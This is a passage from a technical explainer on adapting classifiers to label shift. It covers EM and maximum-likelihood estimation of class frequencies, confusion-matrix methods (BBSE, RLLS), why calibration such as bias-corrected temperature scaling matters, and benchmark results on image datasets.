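- The logarithm of a linear function is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave.
- The constraints are linear, so any mixture of two allowed sets of frequencies is also allowed.

Any local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum, because if another set of frequencies had a higher likelihood, the likelihood would rise along the straight line from the local maximum towards it. Alexandari and colleagues also show that the likelihood has an upper bound, provided every class has a source frequency above zero. Any standard method for concave problems can therefore replace EM.

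EM must start with a positive frequency for every class, because it updates each estimate by multiplying it by a factor, and a class that starts at zero stays at zero. More than one set of frequencies may also maximize the likelihood. If a network could not distinguish influenza from pneumonia at all, every split of their combined frequency would have the same likelihood.

With few target inputs, even the exact maximum-likelihood estimate can be far from the true frequencies. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and Murphy, 2022) adds a Dirichlet prior, which favours some frequencies before any data arrive. In its simplest form, this adds imaginary cases to each class in the averaging step. With one extra patient who has the disease and one who does not, the estimate for the four patients falls from 0.87 to 0.66. The log-prior is also a sum of logarithms of linear functions, so the objective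 remains concave as long as the prior does not subtract cases.

### Testing whether the frequencies have changed

The estimated class frequencies will almost never equal the source frequencies exactly, even if nothing has changed. Saerens and colleagues therefore propose a likelihood ratio test for a shift in class frequencies. The test statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods at the estimated and source frequencies. If there is no shift, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, where $K$ is the number of classes.

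For the four patients, the log-likelihood is 0 at the source prevalence and 1.71 at the estimate, so the statistic is 3.43, below the usual 5% threshold of 3.84 for two classes. Four patients are too few for the approximation to be reliable, but the result still shows that the evidence for a rise from 20% to 87% is weak. Forty patients with the same mix of probabilities would give a statistic of 34.3, which is strong evidence of a change.

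In the simulations, Saerens and colleagues trained a network on equally common classes and tested it on sets in which one class made up between 10% and 90% of the cases. Over ten repetitions, the significance test detected every shift and raised no false alarms when the classes were still equally common. Adapting the classifier when there was no shift lowered its accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%, so they recommend adapting it only when the test result is significant.

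Lipton and colleagues give a test for changes in class frequencies that does not need probabilities. Under label shift with an invertible confusion matrix, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the frequencies of the predicted labels have changed. Any standard two-sample test can therefore detect the change by comparing the predicted labels in the source with those in the target.

### Which source frequencies should EM use?

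Every step of EM uses the source frequencies $\pi_k$, which can be computed in two ways. Saerens and colleagues count the labels in the training set, while Alexandari and colleagues average the classifier's predicted probabilities over the calibration set. The two methods agree if the classifier has no systematic bias, but otherwise the choice can matter a great deal.

Alexandari and colleagues use the average prediction as the source frequencies and justify this choice with a short proof. Suppose there is no shift and the data are unlimited. EM starts at the source frequencies, so its first step leaves the probabilities unchanged, and its new estimate is the average prediction. The estimate therefore stays the same, as it should, only if the source frequencies equal the average prediction. Otherwise, EM estimates a shift that does not exist.

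In the example with classes A and B from the discussion of calibration error, the classifier gives A a probability of 0.8 on half of the inputs and 0.2 on the other half. The average prediction is 0.5, although only 40% of the inputs are A. Suppose the target has the same distribution as the source. With the label-based frequency of 0.4, EM raises the estimate to 0.5 in the first step and 0.56 in the second, and it settles at 0.7. On 100 inputs, the likelihood ratio statistic would be 11.8, so the test would also indicate a shift.

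If EM starts from the prediction-based frequency of 0.5, it stays there. The true frequency of A is not 0.5, but the importance weight is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the probabilities correctly remain unchanged. Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) removes the disagreement between the prediction-based and label-based frequencies by making the average prediction on the calibration set equal to the label-based frequency, here 0.4.

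Alexandari and colleagues compared the two choices on the diabetic retinopathy data, where 73% of the source images are healthy. They created target sets with 50% or 90% healthy images and measured how much EM changed the accuracy. The table gives the median change in percentage points over 100 trials, with 1,500 calibration images:

| Correction | 50% healthy, averaged predictions | 50% healthy, label counts | 90% healthy, averaged predictions | 90% healthy, label counts |
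|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.2 | −3.4 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| TS | +2.7 | −65.3 | +2.1 | −91.8 |
| No-bias vector scaling | +4.2 | −4.6 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| BCTS | +4.6 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| VS | +4.6 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +3.7 |

With temperature scaling (TS) and label counts, EM lowered accuracy by 65 to 92 points across all calibration set sizes. After a 92-point loss, the adapted classifier was wrong on nearly every image. BCTS and vector scaling (VS) gave the same median result with either choice.

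Alexandari and colleagues suggest that rare classes cause such failures, because EM divides by the source frequency, and a small error in a small number changes the ratio a lot. As an extreme example, suppose a class makes up 1% of the labels, but the classifier gives it a probability of 0.03 on every input. With the label-based frequency, EM's estimate rises from 1% to 3%, 9%, 22% and 47%, and continues towards 100%. The estimate stays at 3% if EM uses the prediction-based frequency instead. TS can create this bias, since a temperature above 1 tends to raise the small probabilities of rare classes.

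Later evidence on which source frequencies to use is mixed. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses the term "implicit prior" for the source frequencies consistent with a model's own probabilities. In an exploratory simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities, the implicit prior worked at least as well in EM as the true source frequencies. But in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) got better results with label counts on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. When they converted estimated frequencies into importance weights, dividing by label counts worked better than dividing by averaged predictions for classifiers with no correction or a simple one. The classes in both datasets are about equally common, so no source frequency is close to zero, which may be why label counts did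 no harm. Correcting the systematic bias first makes the choice unimportant.

QuaPy, a Python library for estimating class frequencies, runs EM with label counts and no calibration by default, according to its manual, *Quantification Methods*. A user who turns on TS and changes nothing else gets TS with label counts, the worst combination, which failed on the retinopathy data. The library also offers EMQ_BCTS, a ready-made version with the settings that Alexandari and colleagues recommend.

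Averaging the predictions protects against finding a shift where there is none, but the estimates can still be wrong when the shift is real. Suppose the share of A rises from 40% to 80%. In the source, the classifier gives A a probability of 0.8 on 35 of the 40 A inputs and 15 of the 60 B inputs. Among 100 target inputs, we therefore expect it to give A that probability on 70 of the 80 A inputs and 5 of the 20 B inputs, or 75 in total. EM uses the uncorrected probabilities and their average to estimate weights of 1.83 for A and 0.17 for B. The true weights are 0.8/0.4 = 2 and 0.2/0.6 = 0.33.

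### Estimating the weights from a confusion matrix

Black-box shift estimation (BBSE), which Lipton and colleagues introduced under this name, does not require calibrated probabilities. It relies on the fact that a classifier's predicted label depends only on the input. Since label shift does not change the inputs typical of each class, the classifier mislabels the same share of each class in the target as in the source. In the A/B example, the confusion matrix for the source is:

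| | True class A | True class B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Predicted B | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each cell is a share of all source inputs. If A becomes $w_A$ times as common and B becomes $w_B$ times as common, the first column grows by a factor of $w_A$ and the second by a factor of $w_B$. The new row totals are the shares of target inputs with each predicted label, which one can count without knowing the true labels. In the target above, they are 0.75 and 0.25:

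$$0.35\,w_A + 0.15\,w_B = 0.75$$
$$0.05\,w_A + 0.45\,w_B = 0.25$$

The solution is $w_A = 2$ and $w_B = 1/3$, which are the true weights. Simply counting the predicted labels would have put the share of A at 75%, but multiplying the source frequency by the weight gives the correct 0.4 × 2 = 80%. With more classes, the calculation is

$$\hat{w} = \hat{C}^{-1}\hat{\mu},$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the confusion matrix estimated from held-out source data and $\hat{\mu}$ contains the shares of the predicted labels in the target. A "soft" version uses the predicted probabilities in place of the labels in both.

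The idea is older than BBSE. Saerens and colleagues described it in 2002 as the standard procedure and compared EM against it. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their work that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966. Lipton and colleagues also contributed a proof that the estimate approaches the true weights as the amount of data grows, provided that label shift holds, every target class also occurs in the source, and the confusion matrix is invertible.

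Inverting the matrix can greatly magnify sampling errors. In the A/B example, the classifier labels 87.5% of A inputs and 25% of B inputs as A, a difference of 62.5 points. If chance raises the share of predicted A by 3 points, the estimated share of A rises by 3/0.625, or about 5 points. For a weak classifier that labels 55% of A inputs and 45% of B inputs as A, the same error would shift the estimate by 30 points. Sampling errors can also produce negative weights. If the classifier labeled 90% of target inputs as A, more than the 87.5% expected if all of them were A, the weight for B would be −0.07. BBSE sets such weights to zero.

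Lipton and colleagues' error bound expresses the same problem in general form. With $n$ labelled source examples and $m$ unlabelled target examples, the squared error of the weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 \ln n}{n} + \frac{K \ln m}{m}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. It is zero if the matrix cannot be inverted, and for a perfect classifier it equals the frequency of the rarest class. The bound is therefore weak if the classifier confuses two classes or if some class is rare. The bound also grows with the size of the shift.

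Regularised learning under label shifts (RLLS) reduces this instability. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, start from the assumption that no weight has changed and estimate only the departure from it, $\theta = w - 1$. They choose the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\lVert \hat{C}\theta - \hat{b} \rVert + \Delta\,\lVert \theta \rVert,$$

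where $\hat{b}$ is the change in the shares of the predicted labels and $\Delta$ reflects the uncertainty about the confusion matrix. In the A/B example, the shares of the predicted labels were 0.5 and 0.5 in the source, so $\hat{b}$ is (0.25, −0.25). Without the penalty, the solution is $\theta$ = (1, −0.67), which gives the BBSE weights of 2 and 0.33.

If the matrix is invertible and $\Delta$ is smaller than $\sigma_{\min}$, which is 0.29 here, the penalty has no effect and RLLS gives the same weights as BBSE. A large enough penalty reduces $\theta$ to zero, which makes all the weights equal 1.

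A second safeguard shrinks the weights towards 1, the value for no shift, by setting $w = 1 + \lambda\theta$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights in the example would be 1.5 and 0.67, and the estimated share of A would be 60%. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues derive a rule from their error bounds that uses the weights in full if the target sample is large enough and ignores them otherwise.

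*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that BBSE and MLLS solve versions of the same problem. Both summarise each input and choose weights that make the reweighted source summaries match those in the target. BBSE uses the predicted label as the summary, while MLLS with a calibrated classifier uses the whole probability vector. In the A/B example, the classifier has only two distinct outputs, so the label carries as much information as the vector, and MLLS after BCTS finds the same weights as BBSE. With a real network, the vector usually carries much more information, and MLLS after BCTS or VS was generally more accurate than BBSE in Alexandari and colleagues' experiments.

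### The full procedure

Alexandari and colleagues combine calibration and MLLS in four steps. The A/B example, with the share of A rising from 40% to 80%, provides the numbers:

1. **Calibrate.** Fit BCTS or VS on the calibration set. BCTS changes the probabilities of A from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.1.
2. **Average.** Average the calibrated probabilities over the calibration set to obtain the source frequencies, here 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.
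3. **Estimate.** Apply the calibrated classifier to the unlabelled target data and maximise the MLLS likelihood. With 75 inputs at 0.7 and 25 at 0.1, the estimated frequencies are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.
4. **Reweight.** Divide these by the source frequencies to get weights of 2 and 0.33, and apply the Bayes correction to every target input. The probabilities of A become 0.93 and 0.40.

The results are exact in this example. In the first group, 70 of the 75 target inputs are A (93%), and in the second group, 10 of the 25 are A (40%).

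Lipton et al. and Azizzadenesheli et al. instead use the weights to retrain the classifier on the source data, multiplying each example's loss by the weight of its class. Alexandari et al. avoid this because retraining takes a lot of computation and because earlier research had found that such weights affect deep networks less than expected. However, their fourth step depends on calibration. They note that applying BBSE or RLLS weights directly to uncalibrated probabilities can lower accuracy.

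Reweighting may also be the wrong choice if rare classes matter most. Zhang and colleagues found that, under an extreme simulated shift, reweighting slightly raised overall accuracy but substantially lowered the average share of each class that the classifier identified correctly. A class that has become rare in the target data gets a low weight, so the classifier predicts it less often and misses more of its cases. A clinic that must not miss a rare disease could still use the adapted probabilities, but it would need a lower threshold for flagging the disease.

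In terms of the network's logits $z_k$, the whole procedure amounts to

$$z'_k = \frac{z_k}{T} + b_k + \ln w_k,$$

so adapting a classifier that already uses BCTS changes only its biases. The first two steps need labels but have to be done only once. When the class frequencies change again, the clinic can repeat the last two with a new batch of undiagnosed patients.

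## Why does that adaptation depend on calibration?

Maximum-likelihood label shift (MLLS) assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct. If they are wrong, it can converge to the wrong class frequencies, no matter how much target data is available. Garg and colleagues proved that, if label shift holds and every class occurs in the source, two conditions are enough for MLLS to converge to the true frequencies as the target data grow. The first is that the classifier is canonically calibrated on the source, meaning that its whole vector of probabilities is right, and the second is that its confusion matrix is invertible.

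### Why these two conditions are enough

Saerens and colleagues derived their algorithm for a classifier that outputs the true probability of each class given the input, which no real network does. A calibrated classifier can be much cruder than this. To see why it still works, let $z$ be the vector of probabilities that the classifier outputs for an input. Since $z$ depends only on the input, label shift leaves the distribution of $z$ within each class unchanged. If $w_k$ is the true importance weight of class $k$, the frequency of the output $z$ in the target is

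$$Q(z) = \sum_k w_k\,P(z, y=k) = P(z)\sum_k w_k\,P(y=k \mid z)$$

Calibration means that $P(y=k \mid z) = z_k$, so

$$Q(z) = P(z)\sum_k w_k z_k$$

MLLS adds up the logarithm of the sum on the right over the target inputs. It therefore fits a correct model of the classifier's outputs, and with unlimited data the true weights give the highest likelihood. This holds even if the classifier ignores much of the information in the input, as the corrected A/B classifier does with its two distinct outputs.

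The condition on the confusion matrix rules out other weights that fit equally well. A classifier that always outputs the source frequencies, (0.4, 0.6), is calibrated, but the sum is then $0.4w_A + 0.6w_B$, which equals 1 for every allowed pair of weights. The likelihood is therefore the same for every pair, so the target data can't be used to choose between them.

For a calibrated classifier, the soft confusion matrix (the version built from probabilities instead of labels) contains the source averages of the products $z_j z_k$:

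$$\text{A/B after BCTS: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{constant: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.16 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix is invertible, with a determinant of 0.09, but the second has a determinant of zero and is not. Garg and colleagues prove that if the classifier is calibrated and the matrix is invertible, the true weights are the only solution. Black-box shift estimation (BBSE) also needs an invertible confusion matrix.

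### An overconfident classifier

Garg and colleagues use an example to show how miscalibration distorts the estimate. Two classes, A and B, are equally common in the source. The input is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 1 in class A and −1 in class B. The classifier predicts A if the number is at least zero and B otherwise, so it is right with probability $a = 0.84$ in either class. Its confidence is always $s$, so it is calibrated only if $s = a$.

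Suppose the share of A in the target is $\alpha$. The share of target inputs that the classifier labels A is then

$$r = \alpha a + (1-\alpha)(1-a)$$

If the share of A were $q$ and the classifier were right with probability $s$, it would label a share $sq + (1-s)(1-q)$ as A. The likelihood is highest when this equals $r$, which gives

$$q = \frac{r - (1-s)}{2s-1}, \qquad q - \alpha = \frac{(a-s)(2\alpha-1)}{2s-1}$$

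These formulas apply when $s$ is above 0.5 and $q$ is between 0 and 1. If $q$ is negative, the MLLS estimate is zero. The published error is four times as large because it adds the errors in both importance weights, and each is twice the error in the frequency. The published description of the classifier swaps its two probabilities, but the proof has them in the right order.

If the true share of A falls to 10%, the classifier labels 22.8% of the target inputs as A. The estimate depends on the confidence as follows:

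| Reported confidence $s$ | Estimated share of A |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.84 (calibrated) | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.23 |

An overconfident classifier makes the shift look smaller than it is, because MLLS corrects too little for wrong predicted labels. At a confidence of 1, MLLS just counts the predicted labels. An underconfident classifier makes the shift look larger than it is, and at confidences of about 0.77 or less the estimate is zero.

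The error is proportional to both the calibration gap, $a - s$, and the distance of $\alpha$ from the source frequency of 0.5. With no shift, even a badly calibrated classifier of this kind gives the right answer, because it has no systematic bias. Its average probability for A in the source is 0.5 at any confidence.

The adapted probabilities can be much further off than the estimated frequency. At a confidence of 0.95, the estimated weights are 0.40 for A and 1.60 for B, so the Bayes correction gives inputs labelled A an adapted probability of 0.82 for A. The true figure is 0.37 (0.084/0.228), so most of these inputs belong to B. The calibrated version of the classifier gives exactly 0.37.

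### Why classwise calibration is not enough

Weaker notions of calibration do not guarantee the right frequencies. The original A/B classifier has a top-label calibration error of zero, but MLLS still estimates the wrong weights from it. In an appendix, Garg and colleagues construct a three-class classifier that satisfies classwise calibration, which they call marginal calibration, and from which MLLS also estimates the wrong weights.

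The classifier outputs six vectors, equally often in the source. With the clinic's illnesses as the classes, all three illnesses are equally common in the source, and in the target 80% of patients have a cold, 10% influenza and 10% pneumonia. The true weights are therefore 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The third column below gives the share of target patients that should receive each vector if the predicted probabilities were right, and the last column gives the actual share:

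| Predicted (cold, influenza, pneumonia) | True source frequencies | Implied target share | Actual target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | (0.0, 0.8, 0.2) | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 12.0% | 8.5% |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 12.0% | 15.5% |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.0, 0.2) | 29.5% | 33.0% |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 29.5% | 26.0% |

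For each illness, the errors cancel between the two rows with the same predicted probability. But MLLS uses the whole vector, and the true weights do not reproduce the actual shares of the six vectors. The mismatch is proportionally largest in the first two rows, and MLLS reduces it by raising its estimate for pneumonia and lowering its estimate for influenza. The likelihood is highest at about 80.2% for cold, 8.5% for influenza and 11.3% for pneumonia.

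The appendix gives a different solution, equivalent to 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4%, which cannot be the maximum because the true weights have a higher likelihood. The conclusion still holds because the true weights are not the maximum either. The estimation error is small in this example, but more target data would not remove it.

### The error bound

Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so Garg and colleagues also bound the error of the estimated weights $\hat{w}$. With $N$ target inputs, the bound has the form

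$$\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{c_1}{\sqrt{N}} + c_2\,\mathcal{E}\right)$$

with high probability, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on $N$.

The first term is the sampling error. It falls by half when the target sample becomes four times as large.

The second term is proportional to $\mathcal{E}$, the root-mean-square canonical calibration error on the source, and does not shrink with more target data. In the two-class example with a confidence of 0.95, miscalibration shifts the estimated share of A by 0.098. The standard error from sampling is 0.047 with 100 target inputs and 0.0047 with 10,000. With the larger sample, nearly all of the error comes from miscalibration, and a confidence interval that accounted only for sampling error would be far too narrow. The factor $c_2$ grows with the largest importance weight, because a class that becomes much more common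 can magnify calibration errors that were rare in the source.

The calibration error after post-hoc correction has a bound of its own:

$$\mathcal{E} \le \mathcal{E}_{\min} + \frac{c_3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the calibration set and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest calibration error that the chosen form of correction can reach.

The factor $\sigma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products $z_j z_k$, now averaged over the target. It is small when the outputs barely distinguish some of the classes, and dividing by a small $\sigma$ magnifies both kinds of error. For a calibrated threshold classifier with accuracy $a$ and equally common target classes, $\sigma$ equals $(2a-1)^2/2$. This is 0.5 for a perfect classifier, 0.23 at 84% accuracy and 0.02 at 60%.

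The bound overstates how much the error grows as a classifier gets weaker. Going from 84% to 60% accuracy makes $1/\sigma$ about 12 times as large, but the actual sampling error in this example grows in proportion to $1/(2a-1)$, or about 3.4 times. The bound can also give no guarantee even when the estimate is correct. If a perfect classifier is applied to a target set that contains only class A, its output is always (1, 0), so $\sigma$ is zero, although MLLS would correctly estimate that every input is A. Garg and colleagues leave this gap between the bound and the consistency result for future work.

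### BBSE as a coarse form of calibration

BBSE doesn't need calibrated probabilities because the confusion matrix can be used to calibrate the classifier's predictions. In the A/B example, the row for predicted A contains 0.35 and 0.15. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.7 and 0.3, the true class frequencies among inputs predicted to be A. The same calculation for predicted B gives 0.1 and 0.9. A classifier that outputs these frequencies instead of its original probabilities is canonically calibrated, even if the original probabilities were poorly calibrated.

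Garg and colleagues feed these outputs into MLLS and call the result MLLS-CM. It gives the same answer as BBSE whenever the BBSE weights are not negative, because such weights reproduce the observed shares of the predicted labels exactly and no other weights can have a higher likelihood. In the two-class example, both methods recover the true share of 10% even if the classifier reports a confidence of 0.95, because they use the confusion matrix, which shows that the classifier is right only 84% of the time.

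The drawback is that every input with the same predicted label gets the same probabilities. An input just above zero and an input of 3 are both labelled A, but the first is almost as likely to be B as A, while the second is almost certainly A. Discarding this difference makes the estimate less precise.

Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, derives a formula for the loss of precision with two classes. If the true share of a class in the target is $q$, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate on a large target sample is approximately

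$$\frac{q^2(1-q)^2}{N\,\operatorname{Var}(\eta)}$$

where $\eta$ is the true target probability of the class given the information that the estimator uses. The formula assumes unlimited source data. Merging different inputs into one group makes $\eta$ vary less and so raises the variance of the estimate. It also raises the refinement error in the Brier score, so a classifier that separates the classes better allows a more precise estimate of their frequencies.

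Tasche calculates the standard error for two normal distributions as far apart as those in the example. With 100 target inputs and a true share of 20%, the standard error is 0.057 if the estimator uses the exact probabilities. The same formula gives 0.067 if the estimator uses only the predicted labels, so BBSE would need about 38% more target data for the same precision.

Garg and colleagues tested the effect of coarseness on their mixture of two normal distributions. They sorted the true probabilities into equal-sized bins and replaced each probability with its bin's average, which keeps the classifier calibrated however many bins they used. With more bins, the mean squared error of the weights fell and the smallest eigenvalue rose, as the bound predicts. For MLLS-CM the smallest eigenvalue was 0.195, lower than for the binned probabilities with four or more bins.

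The experiment isolates the loss of information because the probabilities were exact. With a real network, finer bins would hold fewer calibration examples, so their estimated frequencies would be less accurate. MLLS-CM also performed about as well as BBSE on image data, which supports the view that the advantage of MLLS comes from finer calibration rather than from maximising a likelihood.

### Does BCTS meet the calibration condition?

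No theorem guarantees that bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) makes a network canonically calibrated. Garg and colleagues call it a "surrogate" for canonical calibration and justify using it by its strong results in Alexandari and colleagues' experiments. Their bound on the error after correction also assumes that the correction minimises squared error, whereas BCTS usually minimises the negative log-likelihood. However, Garg and colleagues saw the same performance with either.

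BCTS removes systematic bias on the calibration set, but this is not enough when the class frequencies change. In the two-class example, the classifier with a confidence of 0.95 has no systematic bias, yet its error grows with the shift.

A single temperature would calibrate that classifier, but BCTS cannot fully calibrate some other networks. In Berta and colleagues' example of normally distributed logits with unequal spreads, BCTS would leave a calibration error that neither more calibration data nor more target data could remove. With many classes, measuring the remaining canonical calibration error is also infeasible. The theory thus explains why better calibration should improve the estimate, but users cannot determine from the bound how far a particular estimate is from the truth.

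### Newer theory and alternatives to calibration

Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, removes one of the assumptions behind the error bound. Garg and colleagues require $\sum_k w_k z_k$ to stay above some fixed positive number for every target input, at both the true and the estimated weights. This excludes inputs that the model regards as almost impossible in the target. Lecestre proves without this assumption that, for a canonically calibrated classifier with $K$ classes, the error in the estimated frequencies is at most of the order of

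$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln(N/K)}{N}}$$

The multiplier in the error bound depends on the classifier and can be much larger for a coarse classifier. One constant in the proof is 2.1 million, so the result shows how the error shrinks but does not give a usable margin of error.

The analysis also covers a target sample in which a small share $\lambda$ of inputs belongs to none of the known classes. If the classifier outputs the true source probabilities, these inputs add at most a multiple of $\lambda$ to the squared error, whatever they look like. A few corrupted records therefore cannot make the estimate arbitrarily bad.

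The newer results are less informative when calibration is imperfect. Lecestre finds that classwise calibration removes one error term but leaves another, which measures how far the classifier is from the true probabilities given the input. A coarse classifier can be nearly calibrated and still be far from those probabilities. The earlier bound is more relevant to a network after BCTS because it depends on the calibration error itself.

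Zhang and colleagues have tried to avoid the calibration requirement. They first count the labels of the most confident target predictions. They then go through the remaining predictions in order of confidence, adapt each one to the class frequencies counted so far, and add its new label to the count. Finally, they adapt all the predictions again and recount the labels. They argue that this requires only the top label to be right after each adaptation, not the full vector of probabilities.

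But counting labels is biased if the classes overlap. Suppose the classifier in the two-class example outputs exact probabilities and the method has correctly found a 10% share for A before the final pass. The final pass would then label only inputs above 1.10 as A, and these make up 6.2% of the target. The method is better suited to problems where the classifier is nearly always right, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume high accuracy.

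Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *ELSA*, take a more general approach. Under label shift, any function $h$ of the input satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[w_y\,h(x)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[h(x)\bigr],$$

where $w_y$ is the weight of the input's true class. The source average on the left uses real labels, so the equation holds even if $h$ comes from a badly calibrated network. Setting $h$ to the predicted probabilities gives essentially the soft version of BBSE. ELSA instead chooses $h$ to make the estimate more precise and finds the weights by solving linear equations. Tian and colleagues prove that its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and in their experiments it was competitive with calibrated MLLS. According to *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026), ELSA reaches the lowest variance possible without assuming a particular distribution of inputs within each class.

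MLLS therefore requires calibration, though estimating label shift in general does not. Adapting the individual predictions still depends on calibration. In the two-class example, a classifier with a confidence of 0.95 would give the inputs it labels A an adapted probability of 0.68 even with the exact weights, although only 37% of them are A.

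## How well does bias-corrected calibration perform under label shift?

In most simulated tests, bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) makes expectation maximisation (EM) much better at estimating new class frequencies, especially when the shift is strong. It improves accuracy by less, and it can make the estimates worse if some classes were rare in the training data. Researchers created nearly all the tested shifts themselves, so the results are weaker evidence about real changes in class frequencies.

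### The original experiments

Alexandari and colleagues used four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the photographs of diabetic retinopathy. For MNIST and the two CIFAR datasets, they set aside 10,000 training images for calibration and resampled the test images to create target sets with new class frequencies.

In a Dirichlet shift, the new frequencies are random, and a parameter α controls how uneven they are. In Zhang and colleagues' ten-class example with α = 0.1, four classes had between 14% and 44% of the images, and the other six had less than 1% each. With α = 10, every class had between 6% and 13%. Alexandari and colleagues also tested a single-class shift on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which one class makes up 1% or 90% of the target and the others share the rest equally. For retinopathy, they changed the share of healthy images from 73% to 50% or 90% and kept the relative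 frequencies of the four disease grades the same.

Each result is the median of 100 trials. The researchers compared EM with black-box shift estimation (BBSE) and its regularised version, RLLS, which both rely on the confusion matrix. They measured the average squared error of the estimated importance weights:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\hat{w}_k - w_k)^2$$

The table gives this error for the largest calibration sets, which had 8,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and 1,500 for retinopathy. The last column is for the version of RLLS that uses predicted probabilities, which were first calibrated with BCTS.

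| Dataset and shift | EM, no correction | EM, TS | EM, no-bias vector scaling | EM, BCTS | EM, VS | RLLS, BCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 0.0080 | 0.0069 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-10, one class at 90% | 0.0379 | 0.0424 | 0.0017 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.0034 |
| MNIST, one class at 90% | 0.0032 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0034 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | 1.716 | 0.305 | 0.143 | 0.116 | 0.086 | 0.236 |
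| CIFAR-100, α = 10 | 0.363 | 0.139 | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Retinopathy, 50% healthy | 0.197 | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.216 | 0.423 |
| Retinopathy, 90% healthy | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, EM without correction was much less accurate than RLLS, and temperature scaling (TS) hardly helped. With BCTS, EM's squared error was 0.0002, about a quarter of that of RLLS. Since each class makes up 10% of the source, this means the estimated target frequencies were typically off by about 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points without correction. The error of RLLS in this test was 0.0009 with or without BCTS.

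The advantage of BCTS shrinks as the shift gets milder. On CIFAR-10 with α = 10, EM's error was 0.0006 without correction and 0.0005 with BCTS, and RLLS did equally well. No-bias vector scaling matched BCTS at both α = 10 and α = 1, so the bias terms mattered most under strong shift.

Vector scaling (VS) was about as good as BCTS in most tests and clearly better on CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1. This fits its lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) on unshifted CIFAR-100 images, where separate multipliers for each class seem to help. The results therefore support class-specific biases more than they support BCTS in particular.

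### Where EM with BCTS did not win

On CIFAR-100 with α = 10, RLLS overtook EM as the samples grew. With 7,000 calibration images and as many target images, the error was 0.092 for EM with BCTS and 0.109 for RLLS. With 10,000 of each, the error was 0.088 for EM and 0.073 for RLLS. Sampling error should fall by about 30% over this range. RLLS's error fell by a third, but EM's fell by only 5%, so most of EM's remaining error was probably not sampling error. Miscalibration that BCTS could not correct would have this effect, since it does not shrink with more target data.

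Neither estimate was very informative in this test. If $K$ source classes are equally common, the expected squared error of assuming that no class frequency has changed is

$$\frac{K-1}{\alpha K + 1}$$

Assuming no shift on CIFAR-100 with α = 10 would give an error of 99/1001, or 0.099, and EM with BCTS did only slightly better. For CIFAR-10 with the same α, the same formula gives an error of 0.089, which EM with BCTS reduced to 0.0005.

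Retinopathy with 50% healthy images is another exception. EM had less than half the error of RLLS, but BCTS barely improved EM. With only 500 calibration images, BCTS raised EM's error from 0.35 to 0.40. The error measure weights all five grades equally, so poor estimates for the rarest grades can dominate it.

### Effects on accuracy

Alexandari and colleagues reported accuracy only for EM, so their experiments do not show whether EM also leads to better classifications than RLLS. The next table gives the median gain in percentage points over the original network under Dirichlet shift, again with the largest samples:

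| Correction | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, α = 1 | CIFAR-10, α = 10 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, α = 1 | CIFAR-100, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 11.9 |
| TS | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 24.9 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
| No-bias vector scaling | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 24.6 | 21.5 | 21.0 |
| BCTS | 5.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 21.7 | 21.1 |
| VS | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 24.5 | 21.9 | 21.2 |

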